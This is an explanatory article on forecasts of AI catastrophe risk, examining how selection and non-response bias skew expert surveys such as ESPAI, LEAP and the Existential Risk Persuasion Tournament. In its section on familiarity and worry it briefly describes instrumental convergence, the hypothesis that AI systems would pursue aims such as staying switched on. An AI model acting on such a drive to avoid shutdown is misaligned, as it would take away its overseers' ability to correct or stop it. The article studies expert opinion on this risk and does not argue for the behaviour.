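# Forecasts of AI harm: who makes them, how selection skews them, and how they are tested against outcomes

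## What a forecast of AI harm is, and how selection can skew it

A forecast of AI harm gives the probability or amount of a defined harm from artificial intelligence by a stated date. AI researchers, professional forecasters, members of the public and, more recently, AI models make such forecasts. The harms run from fraud losses to human extinction. Forecasts of extinction are nicknamed P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and range from close to zero to above 99%.

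Two forecasts from 2026 show how much estimates vary. In February, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety gave a median (middle) estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. In May and June, experts on a standing panel estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

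The two groups answered different questions, so the fivefold gap between their forecasts doesn't necessarily mean that one thinks the danger is five times as large. The summit question covered human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and disempowerment need not involve any deaths. The panel's question covered only catastrophes caused by AI that kill more than 10% of people within five years. A future in which machines ran everything without mass deaths would therefore count only towards the 25%. If AI caused a plague that killed a fifth of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, that would count only towards the 5%. The groups also differ in membership. Most people at the summit had already decided to devote their careers to such risks, while the panel mixes computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The gap could come from the questions, the people or both,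 and the two numbers alone don't show how much each contributes.

### Event, date and probability

In autumn 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) treats the post as a sign that such numbers have gone mainstream. The post makes a complete forecast because it gives an event (AI kills everyone), a time frame (the next decade) and a probability (above 10%).

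Many of the numbers people quote lack one of the three, or gain a new one when repeated. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%, with no date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. The two reports may draw on different remarks, but someone who reads only one will get a different forecast from someone who reads only the other.

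The probability experts give depends heavily on the event they are asked about. The panel that gave 5% also considered a lesser harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance, against 2% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by the same year. Someone could therefore make these experts look alarmed or calm by choosing which event to report. The deadline also matters, since their figure for the global catastrophe is only 0.3% by 2030.

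Some forecasts give an amount instead of a probability, and some are conditional, meaning that they apply only if something else happens. The same experts expect the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

An insurer's figure for a car accident rests on records of similar drivers, but most figures for AI catastrophe rest on somebody's judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are making a wild guess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reissued in 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and a co-author argue that putting a number on a vague fear makes it look like the product of a tested method, and that policymakers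 should not treat it as one. Their criticism is specific to existential risk, and Narayanan advises the panel that produced the 5% figure and considers the panel extremely valuable.

Forecasts of harms short of human extinction can be checked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing experts' predictions, asks forecasters to tie each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. The last step, called resolution, is to use criteria written in advance to decide what happened. Harford points out that waiting is a poor way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

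### The forecasters

Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of a subject, such as AI or biosecurity, regardless of their forecasting record. The largest surveys of such experts are the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered.

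Superforecasters are people who made accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. Most current superforecasters finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. It is an open question whether skill at predicting elections and treaties carries over to predictions about machines that do not yet exist. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to debate the same questions.

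The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the XPT, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 5%, since 2025. LEAP puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The public are included because their beliefs matter politically and as a comparison for the other groups, not for their knowledge or accuracy. They gave the 2050 AI-driven harm event a probability of 35%, well below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%.

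AI models are the newest forecasters. The Institute now publishes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 it was 12.3% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100, more than double the experts' figure on a similar question. Career choices and ignored invitations don't skew the models' forecasts directly, but models learn from what people have written, so a skew in the published record could affect their forecasts too. It is hard to say how much of the 12.3% comes from such a skew.

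### Where selection enters

Selection bias is error that occurs when the people or cases under study differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. It can enter a forecast of AI harm through who joins the field, who is on the list of people asked for forecasts, who replies, which arguments they have heard, whose numbers get quoted, and which forecasts anyone later checks.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter AI research, and more likely still to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. In a collection of past predictions, AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Selection would produce this pattern, but AI Impacts concedes that it cannot rule out another explanation, that AGI researchers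 know more.

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from whom it draws respondents, and someone has to choose who goes on it. When ESPAI widened its set of conferences for the 2023 round, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how LEAP recruited 339 people of the sort policymakers would be most inclined to consult. That is sensible for informing policymakers, but it makes the panel a sample of prominent people, whose views may or may not match those of the field.

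Non-response bias is the part of selection bias that arises when people who don't answer a survey would have answered differently from those who do. Its size is the share of people who didn't answer, multiplied by the gap between the average answer of those who did and the average the others would have given. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that these 89 began with an average estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. If the other 91 would have averaged 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average for the room would have been about 40%. The attendees were also unlikely to represent any wider population, since they had all chosen to attend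 a talk on a book with that title.

The same event offers rare direct evidence of how arguments change people's estimates. Over about an hour, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. (Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk, though Kestin put counterarguments to him on stage.) Survey results can therefore depend on which respondents have heard the arguments. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who hear them, or perhaps people who are already worried seek them out. At the start of the Harvard event, however, newcomers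 were about as worried as everyone else. One plausible reason is that newcomers who were not worried stayed at home.

Journalists mostly quote individuals. Besides Amodei and Hinton, the Axios article lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who calls doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. All are famous, and readers remember the highest and lowest estimates. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015), AI Impacts described how public predictions can be skewed. People tend to state views they think others do not share, and those who expect something alarming soon have more reason to write about it and an easier time finding a publisher. Surveys should suffer less from this, because answering is easy and anonymous and most people agree to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts found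 that public statements put human-level AI earlier than surveys did, but by less than a decade, which is modest beside the two-decade gap between kinds of researcher.

Selection can skew the last stage, when forecasts are checked. Harford recounts that Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by heavily advertising his more successful predictions. Forecasts can also be left out innocently. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test before 2030, which means holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's. One dataset of AI predictions recorded the bet as a forecast by Kurzweil, who expects it to happen, and recorded nothing for Kapor, who does not. A researcher who later graded that dataset would therefore grade only Kurzweil's side.

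Surveying the same people repeatedly does little to correct selection bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this bias among the limits of expert surveys and presents LEAP's repeated waves as a partial answer. Repeated waves show who changes their mind and when, but a panel that leaned one way at recruitment will probably still lean that way in its ninth wave.

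### Skew and accuracy

Selection can skew estimates of harm in either direction. Worried people enter safety work, which raises the estimates collected at safety gatherings. But someone who thought AI likely to kill everyone might well decline to build it, so career choice should also lower the estimates from the rest of the field. Kestin and Soares raise this possibility about the researchers surveyed in ESPAI, whose median answer in 2023 was 5% on a question close to the one at Harvard.

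Selecting for optimists could skew forecasts of harm in either direction, because "optimist" can mean two things. AI Impacts uses it for people who expect fast progress, which LEAP's experts consider more dangerous than slow progress. They put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People drawn into AI by a belief in rapid progress may therefore give higher figures for harm, while people drawn in by a belief that AI will do good give lower ones. The field contains plenty of both, and theory alone does not show which effect is stronger.

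A sample that leans heavily one way misreports what the wider group thinks, but its forecast may still be right, because the wider group could be mistaken. Even a perfect census of AI researchers would establish only what they believe. AI Impacts concluded from its analysis that experts' dates for human-level AI were probably too early, by roughly decades. AI has since reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading school contest in mathematics, more than a decade before forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had expected, as Kestin and Soares note. On that milestone at least, leaning towards early dates would have made a forecast more accurate. But this is only one milestone, and it concerns capability rather than harm.

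Selection reduces the weight a forecast deserves as evidence. That weight depends on how differently the group would have answered if the true risk were different. If the people at a gathering would say 25% whether the danger were large or negligible, their answer gives a reader no reason to change their earlier estimate. If they would have given a much lower number in a safer world, their answer is informative even though the group is lopsided. Most real groups presumably fall somewhere in between. In either case, the skew doesn't justify jumping to the opposite extreme, as people sometimes do when they learn that a survey was full of worried people or the industry's own staff.

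Someone who meets a new forecast of AI harm can check it in this order:

1. Find out whom the organisers asked, and who answered.
2. Look at what the respondents know, and at what drew them to the subject.
3. Read the exact question, including the event, the date and any condition.
4. Look for a base rate, meaning how often comparable harms have happened before.
5. Ask what would settle the outcome, and who would decide.
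6. If the outcome is in, score the forecast against it.
7. See how earlier forecasts from the same people or the same method turned out.

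## Checking who was asked and who answered

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a good test case because its results are widely reported and AI Impacts has described its recruiting in more detail than most who poll experts. When the 2023 round came out, Scientific American found that the headlines all gave some version of the same claim, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That 5% was the median answer of the researchers who replied. To judge whether it also describes those who didn't, a reader has to look at the list AI Impacts started from and what sort of people on it replied.

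### The list and the invitation

AI Impacts invites people to its surveys because they have published, not because they hold opinions about the future or know the organisers, and this is the main strength of the design. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author from the six venues for whom it could find an address. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it sent 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced. The remaining 18,459 produced 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

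The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to people individually, announced the survey in advance, offered them $50 and sent many reminders. In 2022, 8–9% of recipients replied to trial batches of invitations, compared with about 17% after several reminders, so roughly half of the people who answer do so only after a reminder.

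Pew Research Center (2025) compiled a list of authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and surveyed 1,013 who confirmed that they lived in the United States and worked on AI. Pew adjusts its polls of the public to match census figures for traits such as age and education, but there is no census of AI experts, so it left their answers unadjusted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relied less on a fixed list. It drew on 272 experts recruited through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, outreach through professional networks and a public form on which people could put themselves forward. Its organisers screened everyone for experience or publications, so the members presumably knew the subject. But a panel like this has no meaningful response rate, because nobody can count the people who could have volunteered and didn't.

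According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the researchers who ran ESPAI's 2024 round think its list probably under-represents staff of the frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. More reminders can't fix this, because they only go to people on the list. It's hard to guess whether the gap raises or lowers the results. In 2023 both academics and industry researchers gave medians of at least 5%, but industry researchers who still publish may not resemble colleagues who have stopped.

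The available substitutes are weaker samples. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some well-placed insiders are very worried, but give almost no idea how many.

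### The 2023 and 2024 results

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the broadest version of the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts randomly assigned the remaining respondents to two other wordings, which had medians of 5% and 10%.

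Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%), then discarded the answers of people it had contacted by mistake, which left 1,580. On the broadest question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three wordings (1,489 answers), the mean was 18.2%, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reproduces a chart of these results that shows a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile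 of 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The median doubled between the two rounds, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next when only a few answers change. With 51% of answers at 10% or higher, the median would have fallen below 10%, quite possibly to 5%, if two respondents in a hundred had instead answered below 10%. In 2023 alone, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. The mean rose by only about two points, and some of that rise could come from a change in who answered, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

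More of the 2024 respondents worried about lesser harms than about more severe ones. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for very powerful AI with badly set goals. About equal shares said they would feel most hopeful with faster progress (34%) and with slower progress (34%).

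### The case against the survey

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first objection in the comments was about the 15% response rate. The commenter argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had. The commenter estimated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on payments and suggested inviting perhaps 4,000 people at random and offering them more, say $100 each.

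Grace replied that the invitation had not revealed the topic in that much detail, and that AI Impacts had already tried offering $100, which if anything lowered the response rate. She also asked where the commenter had got the idea that most researchers were unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than a survey. Those questions are reasonable, because people's impressions of what their colleagues think usually come from a small, unrepresentative circle. But they only cast doubt on the commenter's premise. A survey can still miss unconcerned people even if nobody has good evidence of how many there are.

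Scientific American reported a different complaint, about AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please anyone because it finds money for this work easily, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents, which it does to reduce bias. Funders' interests could plausibly influence which questions go into a survey, but they could less easily influence how thousands of strangers answer, unless they also affect who opens the email.

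Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the forum critic by asking for a numerical estimate of the bias. A little algebra can partly answer his question.

### How large the error could be

Item non-response occurs when someone takes a survey but skips a question or gives up partway. Unit non-response occurs when someone never takes it at all. If a fraction *r* of the people on a list reply with an average answer of *R*, and the rest would have averaged *N*, the bias from unit non-response is *R* minus the average for the whole list:

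bias = *R* − [*rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*] = (1 − *r*)(*R* − *N*)

The 2024 round had a response rate of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. If the non-respondents would have averaged 10% (an invented figure), the bias is 0.90 × 8.3, or about 7.5 points, and the true mean for the list is about 10.8%. At the 2023 response rate of 15%, the bias would be 7.1 points, and at 4% it would be 8.0. Whether 15% is a respectable response rate therefore matters little, because anywhere in this range the bias is nearly the whole gap between those who answer and those who don't. To halve the 2024 bias, AI Impacts would need replies from 55% of the list, and no survey of AI researchers on this scale has come close to that.

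A larger sample doesn't reduce the error from non-response. The 1,321 answers in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the ordinary margin of error on the mean is only a little over one point either way. That margin would be correct only if the respondents were a random draw from the list. The error from non-response could plausibly be several times as large.

On a question adapted from ESPAI, the audience at the Harvard talk averaged 34 points above the survey's researchers. Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question, attribute the difference mainly to who chose to come, but list other possible causes, including a change to the wording, multiple-choice answers instead of free ones, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. The talk is an extreme case because it was advertised as being about extinction, and an email about "the future of AI progress" should attract a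 much less lopsided group.

The share of worried researchers can be bounded without guessing at an average. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, but only a tenth of the people on the list replied. The true share would be about 5% if no non-respondents agreed with them and 95% if all of them did. The width of that range always equals the fraction of people who didn't reply, which is the best argument for the forum critic's proposal. With 2,000 replies from 4,000 invitations, the range would be 50 points wide instead of 90.

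The extremes seem unrealistic, so it's more useful to ask how much more likely one kind of researcher would have to be to reply than the other. The table shows what the 2024 result implies under different assumptions, where "concerned" researchers are those who would give at least 10%.

| How likely concerned researchers were to reply, compared with others | Share of the whole list who are concerned | Reply rate among concerned researchers | Reply rate among others |
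|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% | 8% | 15% |
| Equally likely | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| Twice as likely | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| Three times as likely | 26% | 20% | 7% |
| Nine times as likely | 10% | 49% | 5% |

The odds of a respondent being concerned are 51 to 49. If concerned people were twice as likely to reply, the odds for the whole list would be 25.5 to 49, meaning 34% were concerned. For concern to be as rare as in the last row, half of all concerned researchers would have had to answer a cold email, compared with one in twenty of their colleagues. That is hard to believe, but a ratio of two is quite plausible and would be enough to reduce a narrow majority to about a third.

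### AI Impacts' own checks

Most of the checks AI Impacts has published bear on this ratio, some much more directly than others.

Item non-response was too low to change the median answer to the extinction question. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts works through the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% all quit early and another 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

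AI Impacts adds that if people were avoiding the survey because of its extinction questions, more of them would have quit when they reached those questions. This inference is reasonable but weak, because someone ten minutes into a paid survey has reasons to finish it that don't apply to someone deciding whether to open an email. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

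The vague invitation should limit how far people select themselves by their views on risk, but only among people who don't already know what the survey is about. That group had probably shrunk by December 2024. The previous round had made news around the world that January, and AI Impacts drew both lists of invitees from the same six venues, so many of the researchers it wrote to may have been invited the year before. AI Impacts points out that only four respondents in 2024 mentioned Grace by name in their written comments, but anyone who recognised the survey and deleted the email left no comments.

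In 2022 Grace also sent invitations under different logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an organisation known for its pessimism about AI) and none at all. Response rates did not differ systematically. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time and favouring whatever seemed to work. Comparing response rates also would not detect a difference in who replied, since two logos could bring in equal numbers of replies from different kinds of people.

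Researchers have compared the demographics of respondents and non-respondents since the first round. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they looked up 399 people who had not replied and compared them with 406 who had. They found small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin, but acknowledged that the two groups could differ in ways they did not measure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers with a 20% response rate. Respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work in universities, but the survey team did not find the differences worrying.

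In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups replied at similar rates, with two exceptions. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women made up only about a tenth of the list, so even if their average estimate were ten points below men's, their replying at the overall rate would have lowered the mean by only about a third of a point. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

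None of these comparisons reaches opinion itself. A worried 30-year-old postdoc in Toronto and an unworried one look identical in a table of demographics.

The most informative check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. So worried enthusiasts did not produce the 2023 median. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the topic "a great deal", so roughly 10% at most came from the AI safety community.

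This check can't rule out a difference between uninterested people who replied and uninterested people who didn't. A researcher who has never thought about the subject may take the survey if they find it mildly interesting, but skip it if they think it sounds like science fiction. The Harvard talk had the same problem with its newcomers. Still, people with little interest in the subject are probably closer to the typical non-respondent than anyone else in the sample, so the fact that their median is no lower is some evidence against selection bias.

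Some researchers do refuse because of their views. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve of the nearly 18,000 non-respondents used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention shifting from present risks to long-term ones. If a tenth of all non-respondents refused on such grounds, and all of them would have answered below 10%, the share of concerned researchers on the list would fall from 51% to about 46%.

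### Chasing the people who did not reply

The direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to go back and ask them. Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, after polling four groups about when machines would match people at most jobs. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. The reply rate was about 65% among people from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 10% among members of a Greek AI association. Some of this sixfold gap may reflect how the invitations reached people, but it looks a lot like the effect of interest in the topic.

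The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. The three who answered did not expect human-level AI later than the original respondents did. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no support for their worry, but admitted that the sample was far too small for confidence. The follow-up's response rate was 11%, far below the 31% of the poll it was meant to check. It also concerned when human-level AI would arrive, so even a reliable result would not have shown whether non-respondents expect less harm.

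AI Impacts has compared the demographics of its respondents and non-respondents, but not their opinions. One possible improvement it lists is paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect, which is close to what the forum critic wanted. The earlier trial of $100 offers suggests that money alone may not persuade more people to respond.

Another survey, with an even lower response rate, has given people the opposite impression of the field. In summer 2024, a team at University College London collected answers from more than 4,200 researchers for O'Donovan and colleagues' *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises the result as "Our survey suggests not", because only 3% of respondents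 named existential risk.

AI Impacts criticises this survey for its 4% response rate, for not explaining how the researchers chose the population, for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and for apparently discarding 20% of completed answers. The complaints about the population and the missing checks are fair. The other two are weaker. The formula shows that a 4% response rate is not much worse than 10%, and AI Impacts went on to discard 23% of its own replies in 2024, though for the good reason that it had written to the wrong people.

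The two results don't contradict each other, because someone can put a 10% chance on catastrophe and still name deepfakes when asked for a single greatest worry. The 2024 ESPAI respondents seem to have been like this, since far more of them were concerned about false information than about powerful AI with bad goals. The surveys disagree mostly because they asked different questions, and response rates explain little of the difference.

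### Applying this to another survey

- **Frame.** Find out how people got on the list and who had no chance of being there. If participants nominated themselves or each other, treat the result as the views of an interested group, however expert.
- **Rate.** Look for the number of invitations as well as the number of replies. A survey that reports only replies has left out half of what a reader needs. Between 4% and 20%, don't put much weight on which survey did better.
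- **Topic.** Read the invitation if the organisers have published it. Check too whether earlier rounds made the news, because a vague invitation to a famous survey hides very little.
- **Follow-up.** See whether anyone obtained non-respondents' *opinions*, and from how many people. Matching ages and job titles is reassuring only up to a point. If there was no follow-up, a comparison of people who answered at once with people who needed several reminders is a cheap partial substitute.
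- **Sensitivity.** Turn the headline share into odds, divide by two and by three, then multiply by the same numbers, and see whether the claim survives. "Most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster" fails this test on the 2024 figures, since it takes only a 4% difference in willingness to reply to lose the majority. "At least a quarter of them do" holds up even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer.

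## Separating what experts know from why they joined the field

Even if every researcher on AI Impacts' list had replied, the survey would not show where their beliefs came from, and a reader needs to know that before treating the beliefs as evidence about AI. This matters most for people who work on AI risk, because they give higher estimates than other AI researchers. Studying the subject may have convinced them, in which case their estimates carry information that outsiders lack. Or they may have chosen the job because they were already worried, in which case their estimates mostly reflect who chose to enter the field.

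### Why a single survey can't tell the difference

Imagine two fields. In one, every researcher starts out putting the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and those who happen to take up safety research learn things that raise their estimate to 25%. In the other, nobody ever changes their mind. A tenth of researchers have always believed 25%, and they are the ones who go into safety. A survey of either field would find safety researchers at 25% and everyone else at 5%. In general:

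gap now = gap before the insiders joined + (insiders' change since then − outsiders' change since then)

One survey measures only the left-hand side.

Following people over time would help separate what experts learn in the field from why they joined it. Researchers would ask students to estimate the risk of harm from AI before they chose a speciality, then ask again some years later. They would also survey classmates who went into other fields for comparison, because news about AI changes everybody's estimates.

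Researchers would also have to track people who leave the field. Suppose ten people take up safety research, each estimating a 10% chance of a given harm from AI. After a year, five have raised their estimates to 15% and five have lowered theirs to 5%, so the average is still 10%. If the five who lowered their estimates then move to other jobs, a survey of those who remain finds an average of 15%, which wrongly suggests that studying the subject raises people's estimates. Comparing leavers' last estimates with those of colleagues who stayed would reveal this bias.

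A third approach is to choose at random who reads the arguments, so that readers and non-readers initially differ only by chance. Any systematic difference in their later estimates then comes from the reading. But false arguments can also persuade people, so even a clear rise in estimates among readers would not show that the rise was justified.

### Familiarity and worry

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers direct evidence that knowledge and worry are correlated. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The safety ideas included instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the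 same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

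The correlation is small, with differences in familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and it may come largely from a handful of people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also supported Field's work. The safety researchers' average answers are all exact sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 out of 4, which is a guess, and familiarity had nothing to do with worry among everyone else, the seven would still produce a correlation of roughly −0.2.

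Familiarity with a field's vocabulary is a poor sign of whether its claims are true. People who can define transubstantiation are more likely than average to believe in it, since people usually learn the word by growing up Catholic. Similarly, the term "instrumental convergence" circulates mostly among people who take the idea seriously. Field also found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so if familiarity counts as knowledge, both the more worried and the less worried participants lacked some. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else.

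Field also ran a small experiment, randomly assigning each participant one of four short passages to read before rating the nine statements again. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED news story that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Worry rose a little after the reading, but Field couldn't distinguish the change from chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

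This is weak evidence that arguments fail to change experts' minds. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, although comparing each person's answers before and after helps somewhat. The reading also took less than five minutes, a poor substitute for years of study. The hour-long talk at Harvard changed its audience's views much more, but those people had chosen to come.

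### Safety leaders at the 2026 summit

The summit survey of February 2026 shows the difficulty at its plainest, because almost everyone who answered had already made the career choice. Around the median of 25%, the middle half of the 59 answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 70% or more, which helped to raise the mean to 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the *median* among ESPAI's researchers in 2023. (The summit question covered every cause, so its answers should run somewhat higher.)

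People who had made much the same career choice gave estimates from 5% to 95%, so the choice evidently doesn't determine anyone's estimate. It seems more likely to set a minimum. But the survey can't show whether people with the lowest estimates never applied, or applied and changed their minds. It also doesn't show that insiders' estimates have risen, since someone who now says 25% may have believed 60% when they joined.

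The organisers warned that the group probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated attention. One critic complained that the organisers had picked people partly for sharing a particular cluster of ideas, pointed them to memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that the guest list leaned that way, but replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos.

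The answers fit less well with the cruder suspicion that people in the field exaggerate the danger to attract money for their own work. On balance, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and only 15% chose technical safety research as an area that most needed significantly more resources.

### Four months of paid argument

If experts know something that others don't, they should be able to explain it. XPT tested this from June to October 2022 by putting experts and superforecasters into teams. Over four stages, participants forecast individually, wrote out their reasons and revised their estimates. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all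 causes combined, and the Institute published the AI figures separately.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
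| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |

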